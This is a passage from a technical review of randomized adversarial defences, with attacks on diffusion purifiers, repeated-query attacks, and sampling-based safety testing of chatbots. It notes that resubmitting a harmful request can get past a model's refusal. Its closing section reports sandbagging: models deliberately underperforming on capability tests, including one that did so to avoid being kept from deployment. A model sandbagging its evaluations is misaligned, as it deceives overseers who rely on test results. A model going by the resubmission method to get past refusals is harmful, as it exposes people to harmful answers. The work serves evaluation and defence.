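Fresh randomness has another drawback, which doesn't depend on gradients. Suppose a random classifier labels an attacked input correctly with probability 0.9. The chance that it does so ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so an attacker who needs only one mistake can submit the same input ten times and succeed with probability 65%. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the Nag Factor, after children who ask until a parent gives in.

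With a fixed seed, the classifier uses the same noise every time, so resubmitting an input gains nothing. Lucas and colleagues write the advantage as

pᴺ ≤ q

where p is the random classifier's chance of being right on an input, N is the number of attempts, and q is the chance that the fixed-seed version is right. They present this as true for every input, but it holds only on average. On any one input, the fixed-seed version is either always right or always wrong, so q is 1 or 0. If the seed happens to be a bad one for that input, q is 0 and the random version does better.

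If a random defence has a probability p = 0.9 of classifying each of 100 attacked inputs correctly on any attempt, a typical fixed seed gets about 90 right, however often the attacker resubmits them. The random version also gets about 90 right on the first attempt, but only about 35 right on all ten of ten attempts. The fixed seed gets the other ten or so inputs wrong every time, while the random version still has a 35% chance of getting each of them right on all ten attempts.

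Lucas and colleagues tested randomized smoothing against repeated submission by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouping them into votes. The fixed-seed version did better at every vote size, including the 100 copies that Cohen and colleagues used. When votes are large, repeated submission harms only images that are close to a tie. With two labels and 100 copies per vote, an image whose copies are classified correctly 60% of the time has about a 76% chance of being classified correctly in all ten of ten submissions. If the copies are classified correctly 90% of the time, the vote is almost never wrong.

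### Fixed-seed versions under attack

Lucas and colleagues ran PGD, a gradient-based attack, against smoothing with a fixed seed and smoothing with fresh noise for each input. Robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under the attack, was the same for both once each vote used about five noisy copies. They conclude that the robustness in these tests comes from combining several copies near the original image, since fresh noise for each input added no measurable benefit.

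They did the same with an energy-based defence, whose network learns both to classify images and to score how typical each one is. The defence adds noise to an image, nudges the result towards more typical images, and then classifies it. Fixing the noise made almost no difference to robustness, whether the defence ran this process once or combined two or five runs. The nudging involves no further randomness, so the resistance seems to come from the nudging rather than the noise. Fixing the seed somewhat reduced the robustness of a third defence, DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model.

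*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a majority vote over enough fixed draws performs about as well under attack as the random classifier they came from. The required number of draws grows with the logarithm of the number of possible disturbances. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and if each can take 17 levels, that logarithm is about 8,700. Five copies were enough in Lucas and colleagues' tests, but those attacks may not have been the strongest possible. The smoothing guarantee also fails if the seed is fixed and the attacker knows it. Lucas and colleagues leave to future work how much an attacker gains in practice from knowing the seed.

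### What a secret draw is worth

Randomness does hinder some attackers. For the input with p = 0.9, one submission succeeds 10% of the time, whether the noise is fresh or comes from a secret fixed seed. An attacker who learns the fixed seed can run the classifier privately and submit only an input they know it will misclassify. Fresh noise prevents this, so an operator who allows only one attempt has reason to prefer it. If the operator can't limit attempts, they have reason to prefer a fixed seed and keep it secret.

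A random choice between classifiers can be more robust than any one of them. Suppose an attacker can fool either of two classifiers with a small disturbance, but can't fool both with the same one. Each classifier alone always fails, while a coin flip between them is right half the time. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, prove that for any deterministic classifier, some randomized classifier can outperform it. They reported 55% accuracy under the PGD attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 42% for adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) then used an attack designed for such mixtures to show that the measured gain gave a false sense of security. The theorem still stands, but the coin flip has only a 0.1% chance of being right ten times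 in a row, so it also fails quickly under repeated submission.

The best evidence for random defences concerns attackers who can't see the weights and must learn from the scores the system returns. Such an attacker changes an image by a small amount μ in a random direction and checks whether the score for the right label falls. If the defender adds noise of strength ν to every query, the probe changes the score in proportion to μ and the noise changes it in proportion to ν. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) found in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that the ratio ν/μ therefore determines how often the noise misleads the attacker. The attacker can make larger probes, but these give less information about how the score changes close to the original image.

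Repeating each query also weakens this protection. In *Random Logit Scaling*, Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) ran a query attack with up to 1,000 search steps on CIFAR-10 classifiers with different random defences.

| Defence | One query per step | Five queries, averaged | Ten queries, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the input, ν = 0.01 | 56.8% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Scores multiplied by a random factor, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 41.2% | 42.5% |

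In a separate test with a higher query limit, the attack succeeded on every image when there was no defence.

The random factor in the second row is Dashtbani and colleagues' own method. It only masks the scores, because multiplying them all by the same positive number never changes the label. Every input that fools the undefended classifier therefore still fools the defended one, so the method gives no protection against an attacker who knows the weights and little against one who uses only labels. Averaging may not be the best attack on it. An attacker who receives three or more of the multiplied scores could cancel the factor by dividing one gap between scores by another, without repeating any query.

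Altering the scores deterministically has its own weakness. Dashtbani and colleagues attacked a defence that changes the scores to point attackers in the wrong direction. They raised the attack's success rate from 46% to 81% by reversing direction whenever the search got stuck. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, still favour a deterministic method, arguing that attackers can average randomness away.

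### Checks for a tester

A tester should first fix the seed and attack that version of the defence. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an attack that fails even without randomness is probably faulty. Once the attack works, the tester can restore the randomness gradually and watch how the success rate changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) used a similar comparison and found that randomness added large spikes to an otherwise smooth loss. The spikes misled the gradient search, and averaging over the randomness then broke the defence.

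A fixed seed also allows a search without gradients. Lucas and colleagues choose one to six directions around an image and test every point on a grid. They tried this on a deterministic defence already known to mask gradients. Of the vulnerable images that any method found, the grid found 95% and a single run of PGD found 63%. On an undefended network, the figures were 98% and 92%, so a wide gap between the two methods is a sign of masking.

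The next check is to increase the number of EOT draws until robust accuracy stops falling. *Stochastic Security* (2020) gives 10 to 30 draws as typical, which may be too few. In *DRIFT* (2025), raising the number of draws from 5 to 20 lowered a defence's robust accuracy by about 6 points at ε = 1/255 and about 19 points at 8/255. At 8/255, accuracy still fell by 6 points between 10 and 20 draws.

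The tester should also take more steps and try smaller ones. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that a random defence's accuracy fell from 79.8% after 10 steps to 76.5% after 50 and 76.1% after 100. Accuracy had nearly levelled off, but these attacks all used five draws per step, so the results don't show what more draws would have done. The tester can also remove the limit ε. Any classifier should then fail on every image, and if it doesn't, the attack needs fixing.

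Finally, the tester should submit each attacked input many times and report how often the classifier fails, since the counting rule can decide the result. In one of their tests, Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten tries. Lucas and colleagues require only one mistake. If a classifier is wrong half the time on an attacked input, then over ten tries the attack succeeds with probability 0.1% under the strict rule and 99.9% under the lenient one. The lenient rule suits an attacker uploading a banned image, who needs to get past the filter only once, while something closer to the strict rule suits one who needs a car to misread a road sign in frame after frame.

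## Removing adversarial perturbations with diffusion models

A diffusion model can clean an image before a classifier labels it. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) call their version DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. (A different Nie group compared samplers for image editing.) DiffPure mixes Gaussian noise into the incoming image to mask the attacker's changes, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and restore a clean picture, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Neither the classifier nor the diffusion model needs training on attacked images.

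For CIFAR-10, DiffPure adds noise up to a tenth of the way through the diffusion model's noise schedule. With the usual schedule, this noise has a standard deviation of about 41 brightness steps out of 255, while the attacker may change each value by at most 8. More noise removes more of the attack but also more of the picture, so as noise increases, accuracy on clean images falls steadily, while accuracy on attacked images rises and then falls.

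Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise can only shrink the KL divergence between the distributions of clean and attacked images. The theorem doesn't establish how much it shrinks, and for a single image the effect is small. Changing all 3,072 values by 8 steps moves an image about ten times as far as the noise's standard deviation in that direction, so someone who knew both the clean and attacked images could almost always tell which one had been noised. The noise hides the change to each pixel but not the pattern across all of them, so most of any protection has to come from the denoising.

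### How the estimates fell

In their main CIFAR-10 test, Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% robust accuracy, about 5 points above the best comparable network trained on attacked images without extra data. They used AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, and averaged gradients over 20 random draws.

An attacker who knows the weights needs the gradient through the whole denoising process. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, point out that this process amounts to a network with thousands of layers. Its gradients can vanish or explode, they vary with each random draw of noise, and ordinary back-propagation needs memory in proportion to the number of steps. Nie and colleagues saved memory with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation for the gradient instead of storing the intermediate results, but the accuracy of the numerical solver limits the accuracy of the gradient.

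Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with an approximation that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so ordinary back-propagation fits in memory. The approximate gradients made the attack much stronger. Under PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws per step, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with the approximate ones. The choice of attack also mattered, since robust accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack with the same approximation.

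Later attacks used full gradients. Kang and colleagues saved memory by storing only the intermediate images and recomputing one segment of the process at a time. They also designed the attack to push the denoised images off course at intermediate steps. It lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by over 20 percentage points compared with earlier attacks. *ADBM* (2024) reports robust accuracy of 45.83% for DiffPure with a larger classifier. The original estimate for that setup was 71.29%, and Lee and Kim's was 51.13%.

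In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker every random number the defence would use, and robust accuracy fell to 16.80%.

| Source | Attack | Does the attacker know the draws? | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients, 20 draws | No | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, approximate gradients, 20 draws | No | 46.84% |
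| *ADBM* | Full gradients, larger classifier | No | 45.83% |
| Liu and colleagues | PGD, 10 draws | No | 47.27% |
| Liu and colleagues | PGD | Yes, all of them | 16.80% |

All these attackers know the weights and how the defence generates its randomness. The diffusion models and classifiers differ somewhat between rows, so the fairest comparison for the last row is the row above it, from the same paper. Even that 47.27% was too high, because a longer attack with 200 steps and 20 draws lowered it to 41.02%.

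### The same images with fixed and fresh noise

In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025, since revised), Yuezhang and Wei measured how purification affects a disturbance. They purified a cloud of slightly different versions of one CIFAR-10 image and measured the cloud's radius (the typical distance from its centre) before and after.

The radius grew from 1.00 to 3.28 with fresh noise for each version, but shrank to 0.24 when every version received the same noise. This defence shows the contrast between independent-noise and same-noise comparisons described in the first section. Purification damps small differences between images to about a quarter of their size, but the random draws add far larger differences. Yuezhang and Wei estimate that the draws contribute about 170 times as much variance to the output as the input differences do.

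The experiment also casts doubt on the usual explanation of DiffPure, that it moves an attacked image back towards the original. Attacked images started at a distance of about 1.1 from the original and ended 3.6 away. DiffPure moves the clean image too, and with fixed noise it moves all the images near it to roughly the same new place. The classifier can still label the resulting image correctly, so distance from the original is a poor measure of robustness.

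Yuezhang and Wei then attacked the defence with and without fixed noise. Its accuracy on clean images was about 86% either way.

| Noise | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | PGD, one draw per step | 71.9% |
| Fresh | PGD with EOT | 59.3% |
| Fixed and known to the attacker | PGD | 23.7% |

They split robust accuracy into two parts:

robust accuracy = accuracy with the noise fixed and known + remainder due to randomness

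They count the first part, 23.7%, as real robustness. It is well above the 0% that Liu and colleagues measured for a classifier with no purifier. The remainder is 48.2 points under plain PGD and 35.6 points with EOT, so it depends on how good the attack is and can't be a fixed property of the defence.

EOT leaves such a large remainder because it attacks the average over many draws, while the defence uses a single draw for each image. Yuezhang and Wei therefore describe EOT as a transfer attack, meaning an attack built against one system and used on another. The cosine similarity between the directions of attacks built for two different seeds was only 0.08. Between the EOT attack and the attack built for the seed in use, it was 0.17. Among the attacks they tried, those more similar to the attack built for the seed in use left a smaller remainder.

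More averaging would raise the 0.17, but perhaps not by much. Suppose the best attack for each seed is the sum of a part common to all seeds and a part unique to that seed, and all these parts are perpendicular to one another. With a similarity of 0.08 between seeds, even a perfectly averaged attack would then have a similarity of only √0.08, or about 0.28, with the best attack for any one seed.

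Yuezhang and Wei call the whole remainder gradient masking, a name that fits the part a better search would remove. If no single change to the image works for most random draws, the rest is masking by noise, which does protect against an attacker who can't predict the draw.

They found a similar drop on ImageNet, from 59.0% with EOT to 29.5% with fixed noise. Those attacks computed gradients with a crude approximation that ignores how the purifier transforms the image. Lee and Kim had found the same kind of approximation far too weak on CIFAR-10, where a related purifier scored 75.59% against it but only 24.06% against better gradients. The 29.5% may therefore be too high.

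### Does the noise also damp?

The cloud experiment shows damping with fixed noise, but it doesn't show whether the noise contributes to the damping. Yuezhang and Wei also compared the stochastic sampler DDPM with the deterministic sampler DDIM. They measured how much of a small random change remains after purification, and they attacked each system with its seed fixed. The table shows their results at 100 steps of the 1,000-step noise schedule, the same noise level as in DiffPure.

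| Sampler | Share of a small change that survives | Predicted robust accuracy | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Deterministic | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |
| Stochastic, with no noise added first | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |

The predictions come from the classifier alone. If 23% of a change survives, an attack of 8 brightness steps should do about as much damage as one of 1.8 steps on an undefended classifier. Yuezhang and Wei measured how large an attack each purified image could withstand and counted the images that would withstand the shrunken attack. The predictions are close, which is good evidence that the fixed-seed robustness comes from damping. Many images can withstand only about 1.8 steps, so a small difference in damping produces a large difference in accuracy.

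The stochastic sampler therefore damps perturbations more, by a similar margin at 50 and 150 steps. This agrees with the theory of diffusion sampling, in which the extra damping comes from the sampler's stronger pull towards probable images. That pull doesn't require unpredictable noise, since the sampler's 23.7% is unchanged when the attacker knows every random draw.

The last row is evidence against the original reason for adding noise to the image. Without that initial noise, the stochastic sampler damps the perturbation more and retains higher robust accuracy.

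Earlier comparisons of stochastic and deterministic denoising didn't separate damping from the difficulty of the attack. Nie and colleagues reported robust accuracy of 70.64% with stochastic denoising and 39.86% with deterministic denoising. With better gradients, Lee and Kim found 44.77% and 37.15% at 100 steps, and almost no difference at 200. Most of the original 31-point gap was probably due to poor gradients through the stochastic sampler. On handwritten digits, Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Purify++*, found the best robust accuracy, 93.4%, at an intermediate noise strength, compared with 90.5% for no sampler noise and 93.0% for the full amount. They didn't fix the seed, so these differences can't be attributed to damping.

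### Which random draws matter

DiffPure draws random noise when it first adds noise to the image and again at every denoising step. Liu and colleagues tested attackers who knew neither, one or both of these sets of draws. Robust accuracy was 47.27% when the attacker knew neither, 45.41% when the attacker knew only the initial noise, 35.25% with only the denoising noise, and 16.80% with both.

Revealing the initial noise to the attacker lowered robustness by only 2 points, which suggests that robustness does not come mainly from that noise masking the attack. Either source of noise is enough to spoil much of the attack if the attacker doesn't know it, and robustness drops most when the attacker knows both. With a deterministic sampler, the initial noise is the only randomness, and revealing it removed almost all the robustness.

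Liu and colleagues also tried to increase the damping by training the diffusion model on attacks. They repeat two steps:

1. Search for a change to a noisy image that makes a classifier mislabel the denoised result.
2. Train the diffusion model to recover the original image despite that change.

Diffusion models are trained to remove Gaussian noise, so the method reshapes each adversarial perturbation before using it. It replaces the perturbation's largest value with the largest of a set of Gaussian draws, its second largest value with the second largest draw, and so on. The result keeps the rank order of the attacker's values but has a Gaussian distribution.

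The training raised robust accuracy from 47.27% to 51.46% for the paper's own version of the purifier and from 55.96% to 62.11% for DiffPure. Robust accuracy also rose when the attacker knew every random draw, so at least part of the gain is real damping. The benefit almost disappeared on ImageNet, where robust accuracy under a long attack was 35.31% without the training and 35.83% with it.

### A seed test with the opposite verdict

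In 2023, Lucas and colleagues fixed DiffPure's random seed and concluded that most of its robustness comes from the denoising. Under the PGD attack from AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 67% with one seed, 83% when the defence alternated between two seeds, and 88% with fresh noise. The 67% is far above the 23.7% and 16.8% measured in the later tests.

The attack was probably too weak to support their conclusion. With fresh noise, DiffPure's accuracy under attack was 88%, about the same as on clean images, so the attack had almost no effect. Later attacks with better gradients roughly halved that accuracy without knowing the seed. The 67% accuracy with one seed may therefore also reflect the attack's failure to find effective perturbations.

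The one-seed test may also have left some randomness in place. Lucas and colleagues describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random part and reset the seed for it. But Nie and colleagues' denoising equation also includes random noise. If that later noise still varied, the test was closer to revealing only the initial noise, which led to a drop of just 2 points in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

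The jump from 67% to 83% also fits the later explanation better. A second seed changes the random draws between attack steps without improving the denoising, so a step computed for one set of draws is then applied to a different set.

### Attackers who do not know the seed

A real attacker usually can't see the random draws. Liu and colleagues consider full knowledge of the draws realistic if the attacker has learned the seed or the random-number generator's starting state. An operator can make that unlikely by drawing fresh noise for each image and keeping the generator's state secret. In that case, the 16.8% understates the protection against a single attempt, and the 41% to 47% measured under attacks without the seed is more relevant.

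That protection still depends on limiting the attacker to one attempt, because fresh noise gives a resubmitted image another chance to succeed. The 41% to 47% is also an upper limit, because it comes from the best attacks so far.

Liu and colleagues doubt that any changes to an image work for most draws of the noise. In their test, the attacker knew that the noise would be one of 128 sets and averaged the gradient over all of them. This attack raised the classifier's loss much less than one aimed at a single known set. However, they tested only 128 images and the attack took only one gradient step, so a longer search might have found more effective changes.

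In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that common weaknesses exist. They built attacks against one public purifier, averaging over its random draws, and tried them on eight others without access to those purifiers. The attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, with changes of at most 4 brightness steps. The eight purifiers included simple filters and image compression as well as diffusion models, so the average doesn't measure DiffPure alone. But an attacker who knows the classifier, as this one did, can often succeed without knowing the seed or which purifier is in use.

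Voting over many purified copies would also remove much of the unpredictability. Lee and Kim found that a vote over 40 runs raised accuracy on clean images by 8 points at 200 noise steps and left robust accuracy about the same. EOT suits this version of the defence better, because both the attack and the vote average over draws. This could lower robust accuracy, but voting also corrects random errors and may itself damp disturbances, as in randomized smoothing. The experiment doesn't separate these effects.

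### Low-frequency attacks and TARO

The attacks described so far limit how much each pixel can change. DiffBreak, which Kassis, Hengartner and Yu published in 2025, makes smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels. Wang and colleagues note that it uses a measure of perceptual similarity to limit how different the image looks, but sets no limit on individual pixels.

Yuezhang and Wei's analysis suggests why smooth changes could survive. They found that a diffusion model strongly damps changes that make an image unlike real ones, such as fine speckle, but mostly preserves changes that resemble the differences between real images. The model has to preserve these, or it would turn every image into the same one. An attacker who uses only such changes avoids most of the damping.

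In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) ran DiffBreak against several purifiers on CIFAR-10, averaging over 20 random draws. Robust accuracy was 0.0% for a version of DiffPure and for a purifier that denoises in one step. The attacker didn't need to know the draws. The 0% shows that the randomness gave no measurable protection against this attack, but it isn't directly comparable with the earlier 46% because the attacker had a different limit.

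Their own method, TARO, adjusts the image gradually instead of replacing it with a newly sampled one. At each step, it adds a small and a large amount of noise to separate copies of the current image and denoises both. The heavily noised copy loses more of the attack but also more detail, while the lightly noised copy keeps more of each. TARO then moves the image towards

target = coarse copy + γ × (fine copy − coarse copy)

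where γ controls how much detail to restore. Under one PGD attack, robust accuracy was 74% at γ = 0.5, 87% at 1.5 and 56% at 3.

The version that resisted DiffBreak adds a model, trained on examples of attacks, that estimates which changes an attacker is likely to have made. This version kept 90.1% robust accuracy, compared with 85.4% for an earlier method by Wesego and Rooshenas that also uses such a model. The test covered only 64 images in three trials, so the ranking of the two is uncertain, but both clearly did better than DiffPure.

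Plain TARO looks less secure. It scored 88.3% under a PGD attack that approximated the gradient with a single step, but 71.1% under AutoAttack with gradients through the full process. The version with the attack model scored 87.5% in the AutoAttack test, which covered 128 images. Both AutoAttack scores could fall under a stronger attack, since Lee and Kim had found that DiffPure scored 17 points higher against AutoAttack than against PGD with EOT and similar gradients. Wesego and Rooshenas also warn that a learned attack model makes the defence depend on the attacks in its training data.

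## Safety tests that sample a model once

Repeating a harmful request can get past a chatbot's refusal, much as resubmitting an image can fool a randomized classifier. A typical safety test sends a model each harmful request once and records whether it refuses. But a model that samples its words may refuse a request the first time and comply the next, so a single refusal is weak evidence about how often it complies.

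### How many clean samples a low rate needs

If a model answers a request harmfully with probability p, the probability that n independent samples are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that fails 1% of the time passes a single test 99% of the time and ten in a row about 90% of the time.

To show with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 samples with no failures. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass that test just under 5% of the time, because 0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495. To show that the rate is below some other small value p, the tester needs about 3/p samples with no failures.

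| Failure rate to rule out | Clean samples needed | Chance that 300 samples miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Almost zero |
| 1% | 299 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 74% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 97% |

A single failure during the test raises the number of samples needed from 299 to 473. Failure rates far below 1% still matter in a popular product. At one failure in 10,000, a million such requests a day produce about 100 harmful answers.

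To set an upper limit on one prompt's failure rate, the tester must draw all these samples from that prompt. One sample from each of 300 prompts limits only the average rate across prompts. Suppose 1,000 prompts have an average failure rate of 0.1%. Every prompt might fail 0.1% of the time, or ten prompts might fail 10% of the time and the rest never. Sampling each prompt once finds at least one failure with probability 63% in the first case and 65% in the second, so the test barely distinguishes them. The difference matters much more to an attacker, who can send the same prompt repeatedly. Over 22 attempts, the attacker gets at least one failure with probability 2% in the first case, but 90% in the second if the prompt is one of the ten bad ones.

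### Refusals that flip

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) measured how often refusals change between samples. He gave 876 harmful prompts from two standard benchmarks to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1), giving 70,080 answers in total. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged whether each answer refused, partly complied or complied. A prompt flips if its five answers at one temperature don't all get the same label.

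| Model | Prompts that flip at temperature 0 | Prompts that flip at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Average | 7.8% | 19.4% |

Many flips are less alarming than a switch from refusal to full compliance. Over all 20 answers, 24.9% of prompts flipped, but only 11.4% did if partial answers count as refusals. Requests for copyrighted text were far less stable than requests for help with hacking, and none of the 15 self-harm prompts was unstable by Larsen's measure.

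Rounding differences probably cause some of the flips at temperature 0, where Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to only 17.6% of the prompts. The judge causes others because it sampled its verdicts, apparently at a temperature of 1. It gave mixed labels to 9 (5.8%) of the 154 prompts for which Qwen 2.5's five answers were identical. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other prompts, it could account for more than half of Qwen 2.5's 9.2% flip rate. For Llama, it gave mixed labels to only 1 of the 643 prompts with identical answers.

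Flips became more common at higher temperatures, but harmful answers did not. Full compliance was rarest at a temperature of 1 (3.0% of answers), although Larsen suspects that some answers at that temperature were too incoherent to engage with the request. Sampling therefore seems to have spread failures over more prompts without increasing the total number of failures, much as it spread changed choices over more steps in the earlier examples.

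### A median of two queries

Larsen also estimated how many times an attacker would have to send a prompt before the model complied. The median was two among the 454 of 3,504 combinations of prompt and model (13%) that produced a fully compliant answer in at least one of the 20 samples.

That selection favours prompts that fail often. An expected wait of two queries means the typical prompt in this group has a compliance rate of about 50%. A prompt with a true rate of 1% has only an 18% chance of entering the group. If it does, it will usually have complied once in 20 samples, giving an estimated wait of 20 queries when the true average is 100.

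It is unknown how many queries the other 3,050 combinations would take to produce a harmful answer. Twenty samples without a harmful answer show only that a prompt's failure rate is below about 14%, with 95% confidence. Larsen reports that 69% of the selected combinations would yield a harmful answer within five queries. Those make up about 9% of all the combinations he tested. The samples also came from four temperatures, so the median doesn't describe an attack on a model running at a single temperature.

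His advice on sample sizes serves a different purpose from the table of clean samples above. He recommends at least three samples per prompt because the majority label from three samples of Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority from all 20 on 95% of prompts. But a prompt that produces one harmful answer in 20 still has "refuse" as its majority label, and three samples have only about a 3% chance of catching a failure that occurs 1% of the time.

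### Greedy tests of models that sample

Greedy decoding can make test results more repeatable. For Llama 3.1 8B, one greedy answer agreed with the majority of five on 98.7% of prompts, compared with 90.3% at a temperature of 1. But if the deployed model samples its answers and complies with a harmful prompt 10% of the time, a greedy test may show a refusal on every run.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much a greedy test can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five safety-trained models. For each request, they took one greedy answer and then 10,000 samples at temperature 1.

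| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Model rankings can also depend on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples per request, but to more requests after 1,000 samples.

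The right-hand column counts requests that failed at least once, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would get a harmful answer. It is also very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of the requests would have at least one flagged answer even if the model never failed. The judge must have raised false alarms much less often on Olmo's answers, since only 17.9% of Olmo's requests had any flagged answer. It may have been less accurate on other models' answers.

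Greedy decoding can also overstate the risk. If a harmful continuation is slightly more likely than a refusal, a greedy test may show the model failing every time, when with sampling it would fail about half the time. If an operator deploys the model with greedy decoding, the test matches its deployed behaviour, but any prompt that fails will fail almost every time.

### Estimating rare failures

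Direct sampling becomes expensive at low rates, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They add a vector to the model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs) that makes harmful answers more likely, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the change. Each harmful answer counts as

probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 10 under the unsafe one. In 500 samples from the unsafe model, it appears about 50 times, and each appearance counts as 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 samples from the original model, the chance of seeing that answer at least once is only about 5%.

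The method matched estimates from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It works best if the unsafe version produces the same kinds of harmful answer as the original. If the unsafe version rarely produces one of those kinds, most estimates are too low and a few are far too high. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording could change a request's risk by several orders of magnitude, so even a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk of others.

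In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address variation between prompts by trying to forecast the worst prompt in a large deployment from a much smaller test. (This is a different Jones from the one who studied feedback loops.) For each test prompt, they measure p, the probability that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), and examine how the highest scores grow with the number of prompts. If these scores lie on a straight line against the logarithm of that number, each tenfold increase in prompts multiplies the worst prompt's −log p by the same factor.

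For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third between the two. If it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the forecast p is 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1.7%, for the worst of 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts with one sample each would almost certainly find no failure.

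Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores from 100 to 1,000 prompts and forecast the worst score among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their main test used the probability of producing a specific harmful sentence, which they could compute without sampling. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

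They also forecast the chance of at least one failure anywhere in the deployment, which can be high even when every prompt looks safe. If each of 10,000 prompts has a 0.01% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Later tests were less favourable. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied the worst-prompt forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one example, chosen for its large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

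They trace the errors to the assumptions that the highest scores keep following the line beyond the tested range and that the test includes the kinds of prompt that will cause the worst failures. If one prompt in 10,000 is of a dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none, while a deployment that receives a million prompts will get about 100. A line fitted to the other prompts' scores cannot reveal them. The original results may have been better because Jones and colleagues had one model write all the prompts for each dangerous substance from a single instruction, which probably made the prompts more alike than those of real users.

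Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, the training cut the average squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) finds that estimators can also overestimate the probability of rare events when they treat activations as independent after removing only their correlations. It proposes an error score that lets testers penalize underestimates more than overestimates and that stays finite when an estimator returns zero.

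### Noise as a test of hidden behaviour

Testers can also add random noise to a language model's activations to see which behaviours it disrupts. Shahani and colleagues (2025) found that this noise can weaken a model's safety training. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests in normal use may therefore comply more often when something disturbs its internal state.

Adding noise to the weights may help with the opposite problem, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) reasoned that random damage should make an honest model worse, but might stop a sandbagging model from underperforming before it destroys the hidden skill. They added Gaussian noise to the weights at about 100 strengths, repeated this with five random draws, and divided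 the best score by the score without noise.

When a prompt told the models to underperform, injected noise raised their scores significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. One model's score on science questions rose by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.07 when it was not underperforming. Some increase is expected even without deliberate underperformance, because the reported score is the best of about 500 noisy runs, and some runs will score higher by chance. In another test, Mistral Large underperformed when told that a high score would prevent its deployment. Its accuracy on 30 maths problems rose from 67% to 100% in the best noisy runs.

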